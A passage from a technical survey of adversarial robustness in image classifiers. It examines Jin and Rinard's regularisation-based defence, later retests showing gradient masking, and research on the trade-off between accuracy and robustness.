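The unit in the third row doesn't switch, but it comes close, so the smooth version penalises it and training can move it before it switches. Training can reduce the penalty by bringing $z^+$ and $z^-$ together, or by moving both far from zero on the same side. In the last row the two values are 0.5 apart, five times as far as in the third, but the penalty is almost zero.

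### What two corners leave out

Jin and Rinard justify sampling corners by arguing that if the activation patterns at a set of points differ in at most $c$ units, the same limit holds for every point in between. This is true when $c$ is zero, because the points that share an activation pattern form a convex region. It can fail for larger $c$ in a network with more than one layer.

Suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1. One unit is active when $x$ is positive and another when $x$ is negative, so their outputs sum to $|x|$. Ten units in the next layer each compute $0.5 - |x|$. All ten are off at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, so the activation patterns at those points differ only in the first two units. At $x = 0$ the first two units are off and the other ten are on, so the pattern differs from the one at either end in eleven units.

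A larger gap is that random corners rarely resemble the ones an attacker would choose. The box has $2^{3072}$ corners, and training compares one random pair at a time. If a first-layer unit's weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, a random corner typically moves its $z$ by about 0.017, as with the weighted sum discussed under stability training, while an attacker who matches every sign can move it by 0.96. If $z = 0.5$ at the image itself, a typical pair of corners gives $z$ values of about 0.517 and 0.483 and a penalty of 0.0004, but the attacker can push $z$ to −0.46 and switch the unit off.

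### The claimed result

With both penalties, Jin and Rinard reported 90.91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.08% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit, about 6 and 13 points above the figures reported for the original TRADES network. Training took three hours on one GPU, because the corners are extra images that the network can process in parallel, whereas each step of a PGD search depends on the result of the previous step.

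The test looked thorough by the standards of the time. They used 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, while the figures they quoted for Mądry and colleagues and for TRADES came from 20 steps without restarts. They also checked their attack code against a public implementation. But more steps and correct code don't help if the loss the attack follows is misleading. When a defence changes the training loss, Tramèr and colleagues start from the hypothesis that ordinary cross-entropy will be a poor guide for attacking it. In one of their thirteen cases, they instead attacked a network using the loss it had been trained with, and its accuracy fell below 0.5%.

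Jin and Rinard noticed that their networks had higher clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, and suggested that their penalties led to a fundamentally different kind of solution. In hindsight, the higher accuracy was a warning sign that the networks were not robust.

### The retests

The network that Jin and Rinard released had 90.84% clean accuracy and a reported 71.22% under the same attack. AutoAttack reduced the latter to 1.35%, a figure listed on its public results page by November 2020. In 2021, *LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, introduced a stronger attack that lowered it to 0.21%, or 21 of the 10,000 test images.

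LAFEAT uses the network's intermediate layers as well as its output. Yu and colleagues freeze the network and train a small classifier on the output of an intermediate block. The attack then takes PGD-like steps that raise a weighted mixture of the small classifier's loss and the network's own. It divides each set of scores by the gap between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so that very confident predictions don't drive the gradient to zero. It also tries several mixing weights and targets each wrong class in turn. Even a version that needs at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, instead of 100,000, left only 0.22% accuracy.

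Yu and colleagues cite Jin and Rinard's paper by its later title, but they tested the released March network, not the revised method of September 2020. The network they tested has a clean accuracy of 90.84%, which identifies it as the March one, since the main network in the revision has 69.95%.

They attacked 20 CIFAR-10 networks, and Jin and Rinard's had the largest drop, with accuracy 77 points lower under LAFEAT than under ordinary PGD. The five networks with clean accuracy above 89.9% had reported robust accuracies of 57% to 79%, but none exceeded 36% under LAFEAT.

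The retests imply that the network is both right and stable on at most 0.21% of the test images, since it is robust wherever it is both. Even if it were also stable on all of the 9.16% it misclassifies, it would be stable on at most 9.37% of the test set. The penalties therefore failed to produce stability, which is evidence that random corners are a poor substitute for a search. The result is not evidence against Jin and Rinard's hypothesis that robustness follows from stability and accuracy.

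### Why PGD missed it

The attacks on this network gave very different results. The table compares it with the TRADES network and with neural level sets, the defence whose scores Croce and Hein had to divide by a constant before PGD would work. The figures are accuracies from Yu and colleagues' comparison, with a limit of 8/255 for Jin and Rinard's network and 0.031 for the other two:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | FAB | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
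|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.50% | 53.96% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.83% | 40.98% | 40.22% | 39.77% |
| Jin and Rinard, March 2020 | 90.84% | 77.68% | 27.18% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

For TRADES, all four attacks agree to within three points, but for Jin and Rinard's network, PGD and FAB differ by 50 points. Two variants of PGD did no better than PGD. Adding momentum gave 77.63%, and starting from the clean image instead of a random point gave 77.30%. All three follow the gradient of cross-entropy. FAB follows the gradients of the scores, so the scores must still have contained information about where the errors were. This difference between the attacks is a strong sign of gradient masking.

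The neural level sets network shows a similar gap. Croce and Hein traced it to rounding, which had reduced the gradient of cross-entropy to exactly zero for almost every pixel value.

Rounding probably isn't the only reason PGD overestimated the robustness of Jin and Rinard's network. FAB came within a point of the AutoAttack result for neural level sets, but here it left 27.18% accuracy, and AutoAttack's other attacks removed nearly all of that. Restarts also mattered. PGD with 100 steps and a single start left 77.68% accuracy, while Jin and Rinard's own test with 20 steps and ten restarts left 72.13%. Increasing their test from 20 to 200 steps removed less than one further point. On Mądry and colleagues' networks, PGD reached almost the same loss from every starting point. The gap between the single-start and ten-restart results suggests that Jin and Rinard's network had an uneven loss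 surface on which PGD often got stuck, although the two tests used different code.

In another experiment consistent with this, Yu and colleagues used PGD to attack only the small classifier on an intermediate block, ignoring the network's own output. On seven defended networks, including this one, the resulting images often fooled the complete network too. A gradient attack could therefore find the harmful changes, but not by following the gradient of the final loss.

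### How the activation penalty could mask gradients

None of these tests measured the Hamming penalty's effect on the gradients, so the explanation here is inferred from the penalty's formula. The penalty most likely affected them through the scale of the units' values. If a unit has the values 0.15 and 0.05 at the two corners, its penalty is 0.45. Multiplying both values by ten reduces the penalty to 0.0007, although the unit is exactly as sensitive as before relative to its size. Larger values increase the penalty for units that switch between the corners, but random corners switch few units that aren't already close to zero.

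In a plain ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten, along with the biases of all later layers, makes the values in those layers and the final scores ten times larger without changing any answers. A network could reduce its Hamming penalty this way and, like neural level sets, become harder for PGD to attack without becoming more stable.

Two facts make this explanation less likely. The batch penalty grows with the square of the outputs, so it discourages large scores. Networks with batch normalisation also rescale their internal values, so an increase in one layer may not reach the output.

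Units that are switched off could also contribute. A unit that is firmly off at both corners adds almost nothing to the penalty and passes no gradient back to the image. If a coordinated change could switch it on and alter the answer, the gradient at the clean image would not reflect this, and PGD would find the change only by chance or after other units had moved. This would help explain why restarts made a difference and why attacks on intermediate layers succeeded, but not why FAB did better than PGD, since FAB's gradients pass through the same units.

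Dividing the network's scores by a constant and running PGD again, as Croce and Hein did for neural level sets, could distinguish the two explanations. If large scores were the main cause, PGD's result should fall to around FAB's 27% or lower. If it stayed near 78%, the cause would have to lie deeper in the network.

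## September 2020: the revised manifold regulariser

Six months after the first version of their paper, Jin and Rinard replaced the method with a much more robust one. Their main network from September 2020 has lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the March network (69.95% against 90.84%) but higher accuracy under an extended version of AutoAttack (36.90% against 1.35%). Training still doesn't search for harmful perturbations. The main change is that the penalty on the network's output now compares two perturbed copies of the same image instead of different images.

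### Stable answers and stable scores

Any classifier's answers are robust exactly when they are both right and stable, because two answers are either the same or different.

Training works on scores, which are real numbers, and for these the equivalence depends on how accuracy is defined. Suppose the label is the number 1, and "robust" means that the output stays within 0.1 of the label under every allowed change. A function that always outputs 0.95 is stable and, in this sense, robust, but it is not accurate if accuracy means matching the label exactly.

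Giving accuracy the same tolerance of 0.1 fixes this example but allows errors to add up. If the label is 1 and the output is 0.92 at the image and 0.84 at a nearby point, the error at the image and the change between the two points are both 0.08, which is within the tolerance, but the error at the nearby point is 0.16.

A network picks the class with the highest score. If the right class leads every other class by a margin of at least $m$, and no allowed change to the input moves any score by as much as $m/2$, the network's answer can't change. A penalty on score changes therefore helps only if the margins don't shrink along with the changes. For example, halving all the scores halves both the margins and the score changes, so every answer is as stable as before.

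### Resampling around each image

CIFAR-10 has almost no pairs of close neighbours for the original manifold regulariser to compare. Jin and Rinard therefore make $c$ copies of each image, perturb each copy randomly within the limit $\epsilon$, and build the graph from the copies, which gives a resampled Laplacian.

They prove that, as the data become dense, resampling makes no difference to what the Laplacian estimates. For a function $f$ and $N$ samples, the ordinary Laplacian at a point $x$ is

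$$Lf(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_s(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x) - f(x_i)\big), \qquad k_s(x, x_i) = e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/s}$$

The proof has two steps:

1. With one copy per image, moving the points by at most $\epsilon$ changes the weights $k_s$ by an amount of order $\epsilon/\sqrt{s}$. An earlier result by Ronald Coifman and Stéphane Lafon implies that the limit stays the same as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\sqrt{s}$.
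2. With $c$ copies per image, the sum is the average of $c$ such Laplacians. They all have the same limit, so their average has it too.

This limit describes the slope of $f$ along the manifold only if $s$ shrinks to zero, and Jin and Rinard note that $\epsilon$ then has to shrink to zero too. In training, $\epsilon$ ends up at 8/255.

They then keep only the graph edges between copies of the same image, arguing that in sparse, high-dimensional data the other edges very probably have negligible weight. The distances in CIFAR-10 support this. Opposite corners of the box of allowed changes are 3.48 apart in Euclidean distance, while two random images are about 20 apart. If $s$ is chosen to give the corners a weight of 0.37, two random images get a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-15}$, and even an unusually similar pair, 10 apart, gets 0.0003.

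However, the proof applies when the data are dense, whereas the final penalty applies when they are sparse. With two copies of each of 50,000 images, each copy has 99,999 possible partners, only one of which comes from the same image. When the data are dense enough for the proof to apply, nearly all the weight is on edges between different images, which Jin and Rinard drop. The proof therefore shows that resampling is harmless in the limit, but not that the remaining edges estimate variation over the manifold.

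The remaining edges mostly point away from the manifold. On average, a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only $k/3072$ of its squared length inside a given $k$-dimensional surface, or about 1% if the manifold has 30 dimensions. In practice, the penalty limits how much the network varies in all directions around each image. This is arguably better for robustness, since attackers don't have to stay on the manifold.

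### The training loss

Training uses the same random pairs of opposite corners as in March, $x_i^+ = x_i + \rho$ and $x_i^- = x_i - \rho$, but now compares the network's outputs at the two corners as well as its activation patterns. Apart from constant factors, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ V\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \gamma_I \big\| f(x_i^+) - f(x_i^-) \big\|^2 + \gamma_H H(x_i^+, x_i^-) \Big] + \gamma_K \|f\|_K^2$$

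The accuracy term $V$ compares the output for the unaltered image with its label. The second term is the new output penalty, which needs no distance weight because the two corners are always equally far apart. $H$ is the Hamming penalty from March, which penalises units that switch on or off between the corners. The last term is the ambient penalty, in practice ordinary weight decay with a strength of 0.0005. Only $V$ uses labels, so the loss separates accuracy from stability as fully as TRADES does.

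The main network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs under gradually increasing pressure for stability. The perturbation limit grew from 2/255 to 8/255 between epochs 10 and 35, while $\gamma_I$ rose from 0.8 to 8 and $\gamma_H$ from 2,400 to 24,000 between epochs 20 and 80. The extra computation is about two more passes through the network, which can run in parallel with the pass for the clean image.

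### Random corners against a search

A linear function shows what the output penalty controls. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the outputs at the two corners differ by $2\,w \cdot \rho$. The signs in $\rho$ are independent, so the cross terms average to zero when this is squared, and the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2\,w \cdot \rho)^2\big] = 4\epsilon^2 \|w\|_2^2$$

An attacker matches the sign of each input change to the sign of the corresponding weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this changes the output by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In 3,072 dimensions, $\|w\|_1$ ranges from one to 55 times $\|w\|_2$.

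The penalty is the same at both ends of this range. A function with a single weight of 0.554 and one with 3,072 weights of 0.01 have the same Euclidean norm, so both have an expected penalty of 0.0012 at the 8/255 limit. But an attacker can change the first function's output by only 0.017 and the second's by 0.96.

If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the worst change is $\|w\|_2$ times that limit. The penalty does control this quantity, so the method should do relatively better against Euclidean attacks than against per-pixel ones.

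Goodfellow and colleagues had tried random corners in training in 2014, as a control experiment for adversarial training on MNIST. They attacked each network with a one-step attack and a limit of 0.25:

| Training | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random noise between −0.25 and +0.25 on each pixel | 90.4% |
| Random corners, −0.25 or +0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

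Random corners barely helped, but that experiment used the noisy images as ordinary labelled examples. Noise often has little effect there because it raises a score as often as it lowers it. Jin and Rinard square the difference between the outputs, so positive and negative changes can't cancel. Their penalty therefore always acts to reduce the slope, even if it measures the slope in the wrong norm.

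In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a related result about decision boundaries. For linear classifiers, and others whose boundaries curve only slightly, changing the answer with a random perturbation requires one about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest that would work, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. They also found that this factor falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$ if an attacker can search within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, searching a random subspace of 31 dimensions, or 1% of the total, reduces the factor from 55 to 10.

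A corner perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Even if random corner perturbations don't change the network's answer, the decision boundary might be only 0.03 away in the worst direction. To withstand every Euclidean change of 0.5, a network with gently curved boundaries would have to withstand typical random perturbations with a length of about 28, 16 times that of a corner perturbation. The output penalty can make a network this stable because it keeps shrinking the difference between the outputs at the corners long after the answers agree. But it also flattens functions that were never vulnerable, like the one with a single large weight, which may partly explain the network's low clean accuracy.

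A pair of corners also covers only one of the box's $2^{3071}$ diagonals, and 100 epochs sample about 100 of them per image. The penalty doesn't compare either corner with the image, so a function that is 1 at the image and 0 at every corner has no output penalty. TRADES avoids this by comparing the perturbed copy with the clean image. The Hamming penalty only partly prevents such peaks, because it too compares only the two ends of the diagonal.

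Jin and Rinard acknowledge that stability concerns the worst case, while their regulariser makes a function smooth on average. They give two theoretical reasons to expect smoothness to help anyway. The first is that a perfectly smooth function is perfectly stable, but such a function is constant and therefore useless for classification. The second is that the two properties converge as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. For a linear function, though, the typical change and the worst change shrink in proportion, so the ratio between them can stay at 55 however small $\epsilon$ becomes. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether smoothness on average gives useful robustness at 8/255.

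### Results under per-pixel attacks

Under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, the main network kept 40.54% accuracy. Jin and Rinard also ran AutoAttack+, which adds versions of Auto-PGD and FAB with five random restarts to the standard attacks. This reduced accuracy to 36.90%. The 3.6-point drop is close to those AutoAttack caused for Mądry and colleagues' network (3.0 points) and for TRADES (3.4 points). The March network's accuracy had dropped by 70 points, so the September results show no comparable sign of gradient masking.

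They also trained the same network with only one of the two penalties and tested it with PGD:

| Penalties | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalty only | 34.74% | 20.11% | 58% |
| Hamming penalty only | 90.24% | 24.87% | 28% |
| Both | 69.95% | 40.54% | 58% |

The output penalty seems to provide most of the stability. Adding the Hamming penalty to it doesn't change the survival rate, and using the Hamming penalty alone gives a much lower rate. The 24.87% figure is also doubtful, because the March network, which had similar clean accuracy and used the same Hamming penalty, looked robust under PGD but wasn't.

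It is harder to explain why adding the Hamming penalty to the output penalty doubles clean accuracy, since an extra penalty usually makes the labels harder to fit. Perhaps the Hamming penalty makes the network easier to train, or the weight that suits the two penalties together is too high for the output penalty alone.

Jin and Rinard describe their work as the first approach based only on regularisation to achieve results comparable to standard adversarial training. Their accuracy against PGD is 40.54%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training, but their clean accuracy is 17 points lower. They cite only one other regulariser with non-trivial robustness, by Pang and colleagues, which has a reported robust accuracy of 24.8%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a network from that work, its accuracy fell to 0.00%, so retaining accuracy under AutoAttack+ is an achievement for a method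 of this kind.

However, it was not the first to do so. Croce and Hein's (2020) public list of results, *AutoAttack*, includes a network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained in 2019 with curvature regularisation. This method penalises how fast the gradient of the loss changes near each image, along a direction taken from the gradient itself, and needs no multi-step search. The network has 83.11% clean accuracy and 38.50% under AutoAttack, both better than Jin and Rinard's, though it is also much wider. The choice of direction may explain some of the difference, since the gradient's direction is much more relevant to an attacker than a random one.

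The speed advantage is also smaller than it first appears. Jin and Rinard trained for three hours on one GPU, compared with a quoted 80 hours for adversarial training with PGD. But by early 2020, Eric Wong and colleagues had shown that adversarial training can work with a one-step search, which needs far less computation. Their ResNet-18 is on the same list, with 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% under AutoAttack.

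### Euclidean and Wasserstein attacks

Under AutoAttack+ with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the main network kept 57.53% accuracy. Jin and Rinard compare this with less than 5% for a network adversarially trained against per-pixel changes, and conclude that adversarial training doesn't transfer well to other kinds of perturbation.

That baseline is misleadingly low. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 against per-pixel changes only and found 59.8% accuracy at the same Euclidean limit. They then continued training for three epochs, alternating between per-pixel attacks and attacks that limit the sum of all changes. This improved Euclidean robustness further, even though the network never trained on Euclidean attacks:

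| ResNet-18 | Clean | Per-pixel limit 8/255 | Euclidean limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, per-pixel | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% |
| The same, after three more epochs | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% |
| Jin and Rinard, September 2020 | 69.95% | 36.90% | 57.53% |

Jin and Rinard's network is less accurate than the ordinary adversarially trained network in every column, but the share of correct answers each keeps under attack fits the linear analysis. Under the Euclidean attack, Jin and Rinard's network keeps 82% of its correct answers, compared with 71% for the adversarially trained network. Under the per-pixel attack, the figures are 53% and 57%. This is only suggestive, because the two networks classify different sets of images correctly before the attack.

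The third test used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness an attacker moves between pixels and how far. A distance of 0.1 is roughly equivalent to moving a tenth of the image's total brightness by one pixel. The attack came from *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019), where it reduced an ordinary network to 3% accuracy at this distance. A network adversarially trained against the attack had 76% accuracy, and one proven robust to per-pixel changes of 2/255 had 61%. Jin and Rinard's network had 66.02%, four points below its accuracy on unaltered images.

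This result is a poor measure of true robustness, because the attack is weak. After each step, the attack has to bring the image back within the allowed distance, but it does so only approximately. In a simple test in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020), the correct answer lay at a distance of 0.5, but the approximation stopped between 0.27 and 0.44. An image that ends up too close to the original is less likely to fool the network.

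Wu and colleagues computed this step exactly and attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a distance of 0.005, a twentieth of the distance in Jin and Rinard's test. The old attack left 85.7% accuracy with its original settings and 65.6% with better ones, while the new attack left 3.4%. Even a network adversarially trained with the old attack kept only 41.2% accuracy at 0.005 against the old attack combined with their two new ones. Jin and Rinard's 66.02% would probably fall a long way too, although nobody seems to have tested it.

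### The verified network

A stronger attack can't overturn a proof of robustness, so Jin and Rinard also trained a network small enough for an exact verifier to handle. It has two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units. The verifier splits the problem into cases according to which units can switch on or off, so the Hamming penalty should make verification easier by reducing the number of such units. With a time limit of 120 seconds, the verifier proved robustness at 8/255 for 21.04% of the test images. Accuracy under the PGD attack was 25.56%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. Clean accuracy was 36.66%.

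Jin and Rinard's claim that 21.04% is state of the art makes sense only in comparison with networks that rely on an exact verifier after training. Their own table lists higher results from methods that compute a provable bound during training and include it in the loss. Sven Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% by training with interval bounds, and another certified network reached 35.2%, though at a slightly smaller limit and on only 500 images.

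Within that group, the previous result in the table is 20.27%, by Kai Xiao and colleagues, who used the same verifier and almost the same network. Jin and Rinard improve on it by less than one percentage point, with 128 units in the hidden layer instead of 100. Xiao and colleagues' network has higher accuracy on clean inputs (40.45%) and under PGD (26.78%).

### Accuracy and stability in four networks

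Splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error shows where the revised network falls short. The first three networks in this table have AutoAttack results from Croce and Hein, and the fourth has Jin and Rinard's own result with AutoAttack+:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Boundary error | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10% | 51% |
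| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84% | 63% |
| Jin and Rinard, March 2020 | 90.84% | 1.35% | 89.49% | 1.5% |
| Jin and Rinard, September 2020 | 69.95% | 36.90% | 33.05% | 53% |

The comparison isn't entirely even because the first two networks are much wider than the other two, the limit for TRADES was 0.031 instead of 8/255, and AutoAttack+ is slightly stronger than standard AutoAttack.

The revised network's boundary error is ten points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network and almost as low as that of TRADES. However, its natural error of 30.05% is 17 points higher than Mądry and colleagues', which more than cancels the advantage.

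A low boundary error partly results from low clean accuracy, because an image that the network already gets wrong can't count as a boundary error. The share of right answers that survive an attack corrects for this, and on that measure the revised network is only slightly ahead of Mądry and colleagues'. Even this comparison probably favours the revised network, because a less accurate network tends to get only the easier images right, and those may also be harder to attack.

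These figures also don't show which network is more stable over the whole test set, because they don't include how often a network's wrong answer stays the same under attack. If the attack results are exact, the revised network is stable on between 36.90% and 66.95% of images, and Mądry and colleagues' network on between 44.04% and 56.90%. To find out which is more stable, one would have to attack the misclassified images too and count how often the answer changes.

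## 2018 to 2026: must a robust network be less accurate?

Robust networks nearly always classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower on average by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 at the Euclidean limit of 0.5, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

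Researchers disagree about why robust networks are less accurate. Some think the data distribution makes the drop in accuracy unavoidable, in which case no amount of training data would remove it. Others blame the size of the training sample, the definition of robustness used in training, or the training procedure itself.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

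$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The average of the weak features predicts the label well, even though each one alone is almost useless. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.054$, the average has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta \approx 0.108$ can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is far too small to reverse the first feature.

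A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. So a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19%.

The 99% case shows why. The first feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, and a classifier with 1% errors must get at least four fifths of these right. It must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they conflict with the first feature in this way. The attacker reverses the weak features on the 95% of inputs where the first feature is right. These inputs then look exactly like clean inputs of the other class with a misleading first feature, so the classifier again follows the weak features and gets at least 80% of them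 wrong. The correct answers from this group therefore make up at most 19% of all inputs. The other 5% add no correct answers, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong class.

The attack changes the evidence about the label, as with the alternating intervals in the TRADES paper, so the "wrong" answer is often the best guess for the altered input. A change of 8/255 to a photograph seems different, because people barely notice it. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

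A similar result holds for another family of Gaussian classes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training on these classes loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

### Fragile features in real images

For the argument to apply to photographs, they must contain fragile patterns that help to predict the class. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues devised a test for this in 2019, and Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, applied it to five sets of medical images:

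1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a class at random. Use PGD to change the image by at most 4/255 per pixel so that the network gives it that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class. To a specialist, the resulting dataset looks like the old one with the wrong labels.
4. Train a second network on this dataset, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

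The patterns that people can see no longer predict the labels, so the second network can only learn the true classes from fragile patterns. It reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia dataset where guessing gives 50%.

Mouton and colleagues then trained networks with the TRADES loss ($\beta = 5$, limit 4/255) to discourage the use of fragile features. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from almost zero to between 57% and 74%, depending on the dataset. Clean accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. But the TRADES networks did better than ordinary networks on four of the five datasets when the images were blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. On degraded OctMNIST images, their accuracy was 60.90%, compared with 27.72% for ordinary networks.

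The relabelling test is good evidence that fragile features are useful. But a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable only if reliable features can't replace them, which the test doesn't address. The TRADES networks might have lost accuracy because reliable features are harder to learn from the available images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't exploit fragile features, so these features may explain only part of the networks' vulnerability.

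### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off isn't inherent, because images of different classes are much further apart than an attacker can move them. They measured the smallest per-pixel ($\ell_\infty$) distance between images of different classes in four datasets:

| Dataset | A test and a training image | Two training images | Usual limit |
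|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual limit on changes to an image, so allowed changes to two images from different classes can't produce the same image.

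They then proved that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. It gives each class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r} \, \mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)$$

and chooses the class with the lowest score. In CIFAR-10 terms, a frog image is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a change of 0.031 these distances are at most 0.031 and at least 0.181, so the answer is still "frog". No score changes by more than $1/r$ times the distance moved, which makes the function locally Lipschitz with constant $1/r$.

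But the formula uses the distance to every possible frog image, and a learner has only the ones in the training set. With only those images, the formula becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new frog image may well be closer to a training image of a truck than to any of a frog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

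The measurements can't rule out a distribution like that of Tsipras and colleagues either. Yang and colleagues correctly object that its classes overlap, since Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and that the bound holds only for perturbations of at least $2\eta$. Yet with 3,072 weak features, almost any two inputs are far apart. In a sample of 50,000, the closest two from different classes would be about 3.8 apart, or 35 times the perturbation limit of 0.108. The sample would easily pass the distance test, even though the trade-off on new inputs is unavoidable.

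In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (October 2026), Morris, Murray and Stinson studied classes that do overlap. They compared the boundary of the most accurate two-class classifier with that of the most robust one, allowing classifiers of any shape. If the first boundary is smooth and the classes' densities cross steadily there, the two boundaries are at most a constant times $\epsilon$ apart. If the boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A small enough $\epsilon$ therefore has little effect on the ideal classifier. But for smooth boundaries the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, $d$, and the version for finite data needs about $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ samples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, $Cd$ would be over 4,600.

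Network size seems a less likely obstacle. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters a network needs to fit any set of separated points and keep its answer constant around each one. The number depends on the ratio of the perturbation limit to half the distance between classes. When this ratio is very small, robustness needs essentially no extra parameters, but the number rises as the ratio approaches 1. Using Yang and colleagues' distances, the ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 0.29. For the hardest datasets with this ratio, the first layer needs at least about 260 units, which is small for an image classifier.

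### Smooth on the training set

Yang and colleagues also measured how smooth trained networks are. For each test image, they searched within the limit for the change with the largest ratio of output change to input change, and they averaged these ratios into a local Lipschitz constant. In this table of their CIFAR-10 results, the accuracy on attacked training images is the test figure plus their reported gap:

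| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, test images | PGD, training images | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 84.96% | 43.66% | 88.26% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% | 13.1 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$, with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% | 78.81% | 8.1 |

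TRADES with $\beta = 6$ makes the network over 30 times smoother than ordinary training does. But smoothness alone is a poor guide to robustness. The network trained with the gradient penalty is about as smooth as the one trained with TRADES at $\beta = 1$, but has less than half its robust accuracy. The constant also depends on the scale of the outputs, so scaling the outputs down lowers it without changing any answers.

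With $\beta = 6$, the network withstands PGD on 91% of training images but on only 49% of test images. Training can therefore produce a network that is accurate and stable on nearly all the training data, but much of its stability doesn't carry over to new images. Dropout, which usually reduces overfitting, narrows the gap between training and test images and slightly raises clean accuracy. All these figures come from ten-step PGD, so the true robust accuracies are probably somewhat lower.

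### Correct examples that make a learner worse

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how a shortage of data can cause the trade-off even when a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust predictor exists. In its simplest example, a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features. The following values are one case.

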